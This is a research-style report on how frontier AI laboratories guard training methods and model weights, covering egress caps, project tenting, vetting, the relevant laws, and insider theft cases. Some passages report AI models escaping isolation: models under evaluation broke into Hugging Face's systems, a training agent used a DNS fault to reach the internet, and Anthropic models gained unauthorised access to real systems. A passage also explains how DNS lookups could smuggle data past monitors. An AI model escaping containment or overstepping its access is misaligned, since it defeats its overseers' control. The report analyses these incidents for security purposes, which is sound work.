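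The outside checks in the table are narrower than they may appear. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor examines whether a company's chosen controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification covers a company's system for managing security risks. A laboratory could pass both while letting every researcher read every recipe, if it had decided that this risk was acceptable. Anthropic's yearly review explicitly covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether they worked.

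### Controls built for one very large file

Model weights are unusual among valuable files because they are huge and many people can use them without holding a copy. Several of laboratories' strongest controls rely on these two properties.

A laboratory that stores its weights centrally encrypts them, keeps them in a few guarded stores and records every copy. Employees send requests through an interface to servers that run the model, so they never need the weights file. OpenAI also limits who can use the interfaces to its unreleased models and how fast they can send requests, since a thief could otherwise learn a lot about a model by querying it.

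This works much less well for algorithmic secrets, because researchers have to read about a training method to improve it, whereas they can use a model without seeing its weights. A central repository makes the official copy easier to guard and records who opened it, but it doesn't protect the copies in documents and chat messages.

**Two-person approval.** Anthropic announced two-person approval for access to model weights in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI has a similar control that requires approval from several people. In a typical version, an engineer who needs direct access to the weights gives a reason, and a second authorised person reviews the request. If they approve it, the system opens access for a limited time and logs what happens. A thief must therefore deceive or recruit two people, or take over two accounts.

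A laboratory could apply the same rule to a document that contains a complete recipe and that few people open. The rule would not work for code that twenty engineers read all day, because colleagues would soon approve requests without checking them. It also has no effect once someone has legitimately read the material.

**Egress limits.** Anthropic's May 2025 announcement included early limits on how quickly data can leave the places where it keeps weights. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up its weights, and that each takes up one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte. The network lets out at most 1 megabyte per second, and the recipe for training the model is a 60-kilobyte document, perhaps 10,000 words of plain text. The time each needs to leave is its size divided by the cap:

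Weights: 1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Recipe: 60,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 0.06 seconds

The cap only delays theft of the weights, giving the security team more than a week to notice a steady flow of data and cut it off. A thief could shorten the delay by compressing the weights, using several routes at once or accepting a less precise copy, so a real laboratory has to count all traffic together and watch for slow leaks.

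To make the recipe take 11.6 days to transfer as well, the laboratory would have to lower the cap to 0.06 bytes per second, or about one character every 17 seconds, which would make the network unusable. Alarms based on volume don't help either, because the recipe is smaller than many ordinary web pages.

Data-loss prevention suits a small document better, because it can check the content of outgoing data as well as the volume. A laboratory might mark the design document as sensitive and block any message that contains long passages from it. The software would be less likely to catch a paraphrase or a photo of the screen, and a thief could encrypt the text before sending it.

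**Isolated training networks.** OpenAI has described the most extensive recent example of network isolation. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company ended internet access for frontier models during training after a series of incidents. In July 2026, models under evaluation had bypassed controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI therefore built the isolation to contain its models, with protection against spies as a side benefit.

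OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company isolates models in development. The details here come from a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A sandbox restricts what each model can do, and a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates its work from the physical computer it runs on. Network and cloud barriers around both cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI monitors everything that frontier models produce in the cluster. If it detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically stops the job and calls the security team. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

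A leak on 20 September had shown why OpenAI wanted several layers. An agent in training found a fault in the DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

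The incident is a useful test of the egress example, though the agent was not stealing anything. In two and a half hours, a thief using all of the example's hypothetical cap could take out 9 gigabytes. That is less than 1 percent of the weights, so the security team would have stopped a theft of the weights in time, but it is enough for 150,000 copies of the recipe. DNS lookups alone could carry the recipe out, since each can hold well over a hundred characters of hidden text and a few hundred would be enough for the whole document.

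Isolating a training cluster from the internet makes some secrets harder to steal, including the configuration of a training run and the logs that stay inside the cluster. OpenAI also tests these barriers aggressively. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's own testing agents found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Finding these in a test is much better than finding them after a theft, but it also shows that an isolated network can have exits its builders don't know about.

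The recipe, however, soon spreads to ordinary office systems. Before OpenAI releases a model publicly, employees try it out in their daily work, and 日本時事新聞 reports that at this stage the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI itself calls this a large change in risk. The weights are still guarded, but a model that can read the chat and the code can read most of the recipe and could send it out over the internet.

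OpenAI's answer is to keep monitoring every frontier model in use, with particular attention to attempts to take data out or send confidential information to an unauthorised destination. This control bears more directly on algorithmic secrets than any other in the company's account, but it covers only what models do. A different control would have to detect an employee who copied the same information by hand.

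### How much a promise proves

A published policy is good evidence of what a company has committed to do, but weak evidence of what it does day to day. Outsiders can quote the policy back to the company, compare versions and notice when a promise disappears, as with Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic has acknowledged two lapses of its own. In August 2026 it discussed cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, three of them after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". Anthropic also had to correct its February Risk Report, which had a section on the security of model weights but overlooked the platforms on which outside contractors rate the models' answers. Its August *Risk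 Report* (2026) also has a section on the security of model weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

These two cases matter here because Anthropic, a careful company, missed a group of outsiders with access when writing about its own systems. Neither case involved a stolen training method. Anthropic's promise to report important deviations worked, at least this time, since the company told the public about the mistake.

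A laboratory may also do more than it publishes, and OpenAI describes its list of controls as non-exhaustive. Press accounts describe a practice at OpenAI called information tenting, which limits a project to cleared staff. The framework does not mention it, so a reader who treated the published list as complete would conclude that the company did not compartmentalize its projects.

Laboratories have good reasons to keep some details of their security private. If a laboratory published its limit on outbound data and the volume that triggers an alarm, a thief would send slightly less. A rival who saw a list of compartments would learn which lines of research are promising. A foreign intelligence service would know whom to befriend if it had the names of the people who approve access. Knowing the exact rules for flagging unusual behaviour would help an insider avoid being flagged.

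These reasons apply to details. A laboratory could state that it protects algorithmic secrets, name the class of attacker it plans for and report whether an outsider has tested the defences without helping a thief much. Such a statement could use the terms of RAND's levels. Anthropic could have the details checked in private through a procedure it already has. Outside reviewers of some of its Risk Reports see nearly everything and must keep matters such as a model's architecture and size confidential. Anthropic could ask a reviewer with security expertise to examine the protection of training methods in the same way.

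### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that keep people inside or outside the company from changing or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission. The Act has no similar requirement for training methods or other algorithmic secrets. Its incident-reporting rules are narrower still. The category of critical safety incident that covers unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, applies only if death or injury results, and it doesn't cover the theft of algorithmic secrets.

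SB 53 allows companies to remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. A separate body of law protects trade secrets from theft, but it mostly applies after a theft has occurred. SB 53 may also discourage laboratories from volunteering detailed promises about protecting algorithmic secrets. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, so a laboratory that made such a promise could take on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by promising less.

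New York's RAISE Act started with somewhat wider language. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections for frontier models, to reduce the risk that unauthorised access or misuse would lead to critical harm. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both approaches protect the model, and at most indirectly cover a method for training a better one.

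European law comes closest to mentioning algorithmic secrets. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests doing this by "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". A regulator could cite that phrase to argue that a provider should protect its training code. But a recital helps people interpret the law and doesn't create a duty of its own. The requirement is also meant to limit the dangers of a particular model, so it is harder to apply to methods for training a future one.

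The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the article into specific measures. Providers who sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Its detailed measures concentrate on unreleased parameters, or weights. They call for an inventory of all copies, encryption, limits on interfaces, and background checks on people who could get at the parameters. More general requirements, such as defences against network intruders and social engineering, would also protect a design document on the same network. Signing is voluntary and is one way for a provider to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

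The structure of OpenAI's framework probably comes from the code. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet the Californian and European rules, and the headings in its list of security controls closely match those in the code's appendix: unreleased weights, access through interfaces, insider threats, and assurance. The list is therefore a better guide to what regulators ask about than to everything OpenAI does. If regulators added algorithmic secrets to the appendix, companies would presumably add a heading to their frameworks.

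The U.S. Congress has not passed a general security law for frontier laboratories. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not on the methods used to train those models. It withdrew the controls in May, before companies had to comply. A laboratory that handles classified information must follow federal rules for protecting it, but those rules don't cover the laboratory's own secrets.

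In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has since made a broader proposal, that governments require frontier developers and those who host, deploy and use models to secure the systems they control. OpenAI was concerned with break-ins by its own agents rather than theft of algorithmic secrets, but the duty would apply to code repositories and chat servers as well as weight storage. Other rules would have to cover conversations and what former employees remember.

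## What staff and reporters describe of daily practice

OpenAI's published framework leaves out information tenting, and companies rarely publish anything about what their researchers tell each other in meetings or over lunch. Outsiders know about these habits mainly from current and former staff who have talked to reporters, often anonymously.

### The allegations of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known early complaint. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an accusation he disputed. Two months later he published *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that thousands of people across the leading laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or barriers between projects. He also wrote that laboratories stored material on online services that were easy to hack, that researchers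 talked at parties, and that anyone could look through the office windows. He added that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to somebody who knew all the secrets.

Aschenbrenner gave few details, and he had inside knowledge of OpenAI but not of its competitors. His dismissal gave him a grievance, though he was probably worried about the company's security before then. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* names him among the employees who were concerned after an intruder got into an internal messaging system. The same incident made some colleagues fear that China could steal the technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

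He also thought the problem was solvable. He estimated that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea. The laboratory could vet those people, separate their work from everyone else's and monitor them closely.

### Information tenting at OpenAI

A year later, the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the company, reported that OpenAI was doing something similar. OpenAI limited information about a project to people who had been formally admitted, or "read into" it, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of the account, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The best-known example is o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, which OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. Staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had clearance,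 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The policy covered sensitive algorithms as well as new products, as Gülen reported in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (2025), so it protects algorithmic secrets directly.

In the earlier example, a tent would have kept the training recipe out of the chat channel. Tenting also applies to speech, which encryption can't protect. But it depends on people following its rules, and it does little to stop a thief who is already inside the tent.

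The tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said that OpenAI later gave more people access to what they needed without opening other things to them. This loosened restrictions for those people, but it could also improve security, because a colleague who needs one result no longer has to learn the whole project to get it. The new arrangement is closer to need-to-know than the original.

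Around the same time, OpenAI began requiring staff to scan their fingerprints to enter sensitive areas. It kept parts of its infrastructure offline and blocked internet connections from internal systems unless somebody explicitly approved them. It also began vetting staff more thoroughly, although the summaries don't include details of the extra checks. The Decoder describes the internet rule as a way to protect model weights. The rule would also make it harder to send out a recipe stored on the same systems, but not one stored on a laptop used for chat and email.

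SiliconANGLE links the faster pace of these changes to DeepSeek's release of a rival model in January 2025 and the dispute over whether DeepSeek had used distillation to copy OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it was investing more broadly in security, not responding to one incident. The dates are consistent with OpenAI's account, at least for tenting, because the company had already walled off o1 in 2024. Tenting would also be an odd response to distillation, which uses the answers a model gives to customers.

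The barrier around the o1 project is evidence against Aschenbrenner's claim that laboratories had basically no barriers between projects, though OpenAI may have put it up after he left.

By November 2026, OpenAI had built tenting into its offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on a later Financial Times article, describes "tented spaces", turnstiles, and private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. This layout would make it harder for a visitor or an employee from another team to overhear a conversation or read a whiteboard, but not for an employee with access to the right area. A month earlier, federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

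### What OpenAI staff told Reuters

The fullest testimony appears in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation from early November. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees complained to top executives and the board, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. They believed outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology relatively easily.

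Their main complaint was that anyone with access to the shared code repository could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search through it. *Reflections on OpenAI*, by a former engineer, also describes one giant repository, though not as a security complaint. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, have since reached the repository in less than 72 hours, starting from a bug in OpenAI's community forum. They stopped without reading the source code.

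The five people also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code. This supports what Aschenbrenner wrote about online services, at least for his former employer. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), three of Reuters' sources also complained that researchers could change the internal tools for testing AI systems without a regular security review. A mistake in such a tool could let an intruder in, even if everyone followed the rules about who may read what.

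OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository leaves out the critical details of its models, such as their weights, and some of the company's code, and that it now reviews the internal tools periodically. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said it invests heavily in defence against insiders, criminals and states.

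These accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the staff were largely describing past years and OpenAI was describing the present. One of the five sources, though critical of the company, agreed that it has restricted access to sensitive work, so this is probably true. How much the restrictions cover is less certain. They reportedly apply to "much of" the most sensitive work, but not all of it, and it is unclear whether a training recipe counts as a critical detail of a model.

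The answer makes a large difference on RAND's scale. The shared code, as the five people describe it, matches ISL1. The same company could also keep a separate repository with strict controls, which would meet the access rules of ISL2 and, with a formal list of authorised people, would come close to an ISL3 compartment.

The testimony has other weaknesses. Five people who agree may have worked together and left with the same grievances. Without a date for each complaint, it is hard to tell a fault that OpenAI fixed in 2023 from one that it still has. OpenAI is planning a stock market listing and has an interest in looking secure. Radar Digital also points out that the accounts don't show that any leak resulted. The accounts therefore can't settle Aschenbrenner's prediction that laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within one or two years, and a successful theft might never become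 public.

Some of the evidence is on the record or in writing. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote under his own name that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This is his opinion of their motives, but the New York Times has seen emails that show a similar conflict. According to its article, which The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet the release date. The warning was about controlling models, so it is weak evidence of who could read a training method, but it makes it more plausible that other security warnings lost out to deadlines.

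OpenAI has begun to put more staff on security. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, recently took charge of securing its internal systems, and in August 2026 he moved some of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. Only one of AsiaOne's unnamed sources said how many, putting it at a quarter. If that is right, OpenAI gave up a lot of engineering time while competing with other labs. The move came a month after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so the company may have been more worried about its models than about spies.

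### Hiring and vetting against spies

Laboratories have also hired people for counterintelligence, which means detecting and stopping spies. Anthropic hired 33 people for such roles in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, hired 16. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. Reuters compiled the figures from the records of Revelio Labs, which tracks employment.

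Both laboratories more than doubled their hiring in a year. Specialised jobs usually take months to fill, so they had probably planned much of this before the autumn's spying scandals. But the figures leave out departures and aren't adjusted for the companies' growth. The category also seems broad. One job Ma mentions in this context is for a threat-intelligence engineer at Anthropic, who might spend more time studying outside hackers than protecting research from insiders. The 33 is therefore not a reliable count of people guarding algorithmic secrets.

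Some of the new staff do work on insider threats. Constantin reports that Anthropic recruited people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, watching the company's own employees. This goes further than Anthropic's published commitment, which in May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 standard must stop. OpenAI hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security.

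Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly. It gives one reason in the filing for its stock market listing, which says that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that the company expects more. A false statement in such a filing can bring legal penalties, so this is better evidence than an ordinary press statement, though companies tend to list many risks in these filings because a company that has warned investors is harder to sue. Good background checks may expose an invented name or employment history. They are much less useful against the other danger in the filing, that states or competitors pressure real employees after they join. A researcher whose relatives receive threats from a foreign government could have passed every check honestly.

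Experienced security staff may be scarce. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security company, told Reuters that demand exceeds supply. A laboratory that pays $500,000 for a counterintelligence officer may just be hiring one away from a competitor.

### Teaching researchers to keep quiet

At RAND's lower security levels, training is the main defence against careless talk, and some details of it are public. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal article on OpenAI's warnings to staff about honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to influence someone. The briefings used historical cases, including Russian attempts to recruit American diplomats by sending women with champagne to their hotel rooms. Workers at leading laboratories also have to use privacy screens on their laptops on public transport and wipe whiteboards so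 that cleaning staff can't read them. The Korea Daily gives the arrested OpenAI engineer a different name and age from the Reuters account, so its smaller details need some caution.

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that spies rarely start by asking for secrets. They may first make contact at a conference, through a business introduction or on a dating app. Warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast and repeated questions about sensitive work. O'Neill was talking about executives, who may be too attached to listen by the time a security officer intervenes. The same is probably true of researchers, which is a reason to train them before anyone approaches them.

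Reading secrets at a glance worked well in the office experiments that RAND cited, and the privacy screens and clean whiteboards would help prevent it. Lessons about honey traps would help against a deliberate approach by an intelligence service. Neither measure does much about the more common problem of two friends at rival laboratories discussing their work. That conversation has none of O'Neill's warning signs. To keep quiet, researchers have to know which details are secret, and they can't learn that from a list of spies' tricks.

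### Barriers at Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind

Well before the reports about OpenAI, Anthropic said it was compartmentalising algorithmic secrets. In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei talked about "compute multipliers", Anthropic's name for techniques that have the same effect as extra computing power. He said the company told people about a given multiplier only if they needed to know. Very few employees could therefore leak all the multipliers, although more could leak one.

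This is the clearest public description of need-to-know for training methods at any of these companies, and it gives another reason to doubt that Aschenbrenner's claim about missing barriers applied to every laboratory. But it comes from a chief executive describing his own company when it was much smaller. A few dozen researchers can keep track of who knows what without much help. It is unclear whether the rule survived the company's growth, and Anthropic's new limits on who may read its full Risk Reports suggest that it is still working out how to divide information among a larger staff.

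Anthropic also requires several employees to authorise access to core datasets, according to The Korea Daily. This could protect algorithmic secrets too, because how a laboratory selects and orders its data can reveal much about its methods.

Constantin reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This keeps many thousands of Meta employees away from the laboratory's whiteboards and conversations, but it doesn't show whether there are also barriers inside the building. If there are none, everyone in the laboratory can learn all of its secrets.

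The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made its review of research papers stricter and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A paper is the most complete kind of leak, because it gives a method to every competitor at once and explains why it works. Google researchers published the transformer this way in 2017. An embargo preserves the company's lead for only six months, and the researchers can still talk to people in the meantime. Even so, review is fairly easy to apply, since it covers documents that staff have already decided to write for outsiders.

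### Watching for leaks

Google has also used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to check employees' activity and document access logs for suspicious behaviour, according to The Korea Daily. It might notice an engineer who suddenly opens files from another team's project. Aschenbrenner thought that Google DeepMind perhaps had the best security of any laboratory because it had Google's infrastructure. Yet Facade was already in use in 2022 and 2023, when a Google engineer took AI files for which he was later indicted. Facade may have prevented other thefts that Google had little reason to publicise. But this kind of monitoring depends on a thief doing something unusual, so it would probably miss a researcher who reads her own team's design document every week, as her job requires, and remembers it for her next employer.

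By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had fired three employees for allegedly sharing information with an outside AI safety group (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*). The three were members of the safety team who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They responded to the allegations in a public letter, and OpenAI defended itself in an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

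Whoever is right, the case shows why it is hard to control leaks fairly. The alleged recipient was a safety group, and an employee who believes a company is hiding a danger may feel a duty to tell such a group, which the company may see as a breach of confidence. RAND includes whistleblower protection as early as ISL2, and a laboratory that tightens its monitoring without such protection will probably hear fewer warnings from its staff.

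Dismissals also affect what the public learns. Current employees have a strong reason to stay silent or anonymous, so reporters depend heavily on former employees, who are more likely to be unhappy and whose knowledge becomes outdated. The effect varies by company. For OpenAI, reporters have had internal emails, named former staff and at least five anonymous sources on security. Much of what they have on Anthropic and Meta comes from the companies themselves or from a person familiar with their plans. This difference doesn't show that OpenAI is the least secure of the three, since its staff may just talk to reporters more.

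### How the practices compare with RAND's levels

The levels in this table are approximate, because press accounts seldom describe a control in enough detail to check it against RAND's full requirements.

| Practice | Reported at | Leak it makes harder | Leak it leaves open | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project tents | OpenAI | Colleagues outside the project reading or hearing about it | Anyone inside the tent | ISL3 |
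| Separate code repositories | OpenAI | Theft through an unrelated employee's account | Copies in chats and documents | ISL2 or ISL3 |
| No internet access by default; offline systems | OpenAI | Sending files out of protected systems | Laptops, conversation, memory | ISL3; ISL4 if fully offline |
| Turnstiles and closed buildings | OpenAI, Meta | Eavesdropping and glances by other staff or visitors | Staff with the right pass | Between ISL3 and ISL4 |
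| Stricter vetting | OpenAI, Anthropic | Applicants with false identities or a worrying past | Pressure on honest staff after hiring | ISL3 |
| Lessons about honey traps | OpenAI | Deliberate approaches by spies | Shop talk between friends | ISL2 |
| Software or specialists watching for insiders | Google, Anthropic | Unusual searches and downloads | Ordinary reading, then memory | ISL3 |
| Approval by several people | Anthropic, for core datasets | One insider acting alone | Anything that staff have already read | ISL4 |
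| Publication review | Google DeepMind | Papers that reveal a method | Conversation and job changes | ISL4 |

Several of these practices resemble ISL3 or ISL4, but that doesn't put any of the companies at those levels. A laboratory can review its papers, which is an ISL4 measure, and still have the ISL1 problem of letting every engineer read every recipe.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a laboratory may choose different levels for different assets, for example level 4 for its weights and ISL2 for its secrets. Tenting applies the same idea to individual projects, but somebody has to recognise a secret's value before putting it in a tent. The recipe in the earlier example began as a remark at lunch, and its code was in the shared repository before the leadership heard of it. Even if the laboratory had set up a tent when it approved the full-scale training run, the logs, the notebook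 and the chat message would already have been outside it.

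## Insiders accused of taking secrets: the court and company records

Anonymous staff can describe a laboratory's weaknesses, but they rarely know whether anybody has exploited them. Court records are better evidence of that, because a prosecutor or a company has to give dates, identify the material and describe the defences. Such records exist for three cases at companies that develop frontier models. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and then sued OpenAI, which had offered him a job. Federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, over a recording device in a conference room. Only Ding's case has produced a verdict, so most of the detail about Li and Alfozan is allegation.

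### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that makes thousands of chips in a data centre act as one supercomputer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential material to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. He pasted text into a note-taking application on his work laptop and uploaded the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The account eventually held more than 1,000 of Google's files.

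The charges concerned 105 documents about the design of Google's AI chips, the machines that hold them and the software that coordinates them. The definition of an algorithmic secret excludes chip designs. It arguably covers design documents for the software that runs a training cluster, but none of the seven categories in the indictment is a method of training a model. The case is therefore better evidence of how Google's controls worked than of what happens to training methods.

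Those controls were extensive. Google logged transfers out of its network, checked every device, required two-factor logins and closed some floors to most staff. An automatic alert was meant to go off if an employee's badge and login were used in different places. Prosecutors also alleged that only people whose jobs related to the subject could open the stolen files. Even if that was true, this restriction would not have stopped Ding, whose job related to that subject.

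Google first noticed Ding's activity on about 2 December 2023, when he was in China and uploaded more files to a second personal account. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy. He did not mention the earlier uploads or the two Chinese companies he had become involved with. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing on 14 December and resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, more than 19 months after the first one.

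The evidence had been in Google's logs the whole time, so an investigator who had searched the full history on 8 December would probably have found it three weeks sooner. The delay mattered because, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after he signed the statement.

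Camera footage also revealed that on three days that December, a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office in California, making it appear that he was there when he was in China. The alert for impossible locations should be well suited to detecting this, but the indictment doesn't record whether it went off.

Google collected Ding's work laptop and phone on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched his home two days later, the day before his flight, and then obtained the contents of both accounts. Investigators therefore know what he took, but they can't prove that no other copy exists. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Prosecutors replied that he had uploaded more of them whenever investors asked for technical details.

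The jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to set aside the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his new company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August, he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He found that the evidence suggested Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government" only by late 2023, well after the main uploads. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) also quotes his finding that nothing at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the Chinese government.

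Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year and two years of supervised release, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Miller reports as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. He is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

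The punishment is light compared with what someone can earn from such knowledge. In 2022 a Chinese start-up offered Ding about $14,800 a month plus stock, so the restitution equals roughly thirteen months of that salary. A criminal record and the loss of a career at Google are heavier penalties, but they would do much less to deter someone who planned to stay abroad.

The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with Google's resources, so a more careful theft could presumably have gone unnoticed for longer.

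### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI's case is closer to algorithmic secrets. In a complaint filed in August 2025, the company alleged that Li, who had helped develop and train its chatbot Grok, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system on 25 July. He resigned three days later. xAI also alleged that he had sold millions of dollars' worth of company stock that summer, and that he deleted logs and renamed files to hide the copying. It described the files only in general terms, as technology that could save a competitor years of work.

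xAI's security software had recorded the activity, but staff discovered it in a review of the logs on 11 August. By then 17 days had passed and Li had been gone for two weeks. The company says he admitted taking files when it met him and his lawyer later that week.

In early September, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor while xAI tried to secure its material. Courts issue such orders to prevent harm before they have heard all the evidence, so the order was not a finding that the allegations were true.

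xAI sued OpenAI later that month, alleging that it had recruited Li and others to obtain xAI's secrets. The complaint accused a second engineer of copying source code. It also accused a former finance executive of taking to OpenAI what he knew about building data centres quickly, which is much harder to trace than a file. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file an amended version. xAI had described what its former employees did, but it had not alleged enough facts to show that OpenAI told them to take anything or used what they took.

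When departing staff take a company's secrets to a competitor, the company commonly has evidence of the copying on its own systems, but it can't look inside the competitor for any use of the secrets until a court allows it.

### The device in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for hidden surveillance equipment found a recorder in a conference room where executives met. It was plugged into the back of a television, behind a small piece of toilet paper (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). OpenAI described the device as sophisticated, with strong encryption and a data transmission method designed to evade monitoring. The company believed an employee had planted it only a few days earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device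 In Conference Room* (2026).

According to the FBI, Alfozan had spent the last week of September asking a chatbot, through his spouse's account, how to build and install a recorder and encrypt the recordings. He had also asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where leaders sat. On 5 October, security cameras filmed him looking behind the television after the device was gone. Around the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room. OpenAI used its own models to study the device and work out who had planted it. The company dismissed Alfozan on 9 October, the day of his arrest.

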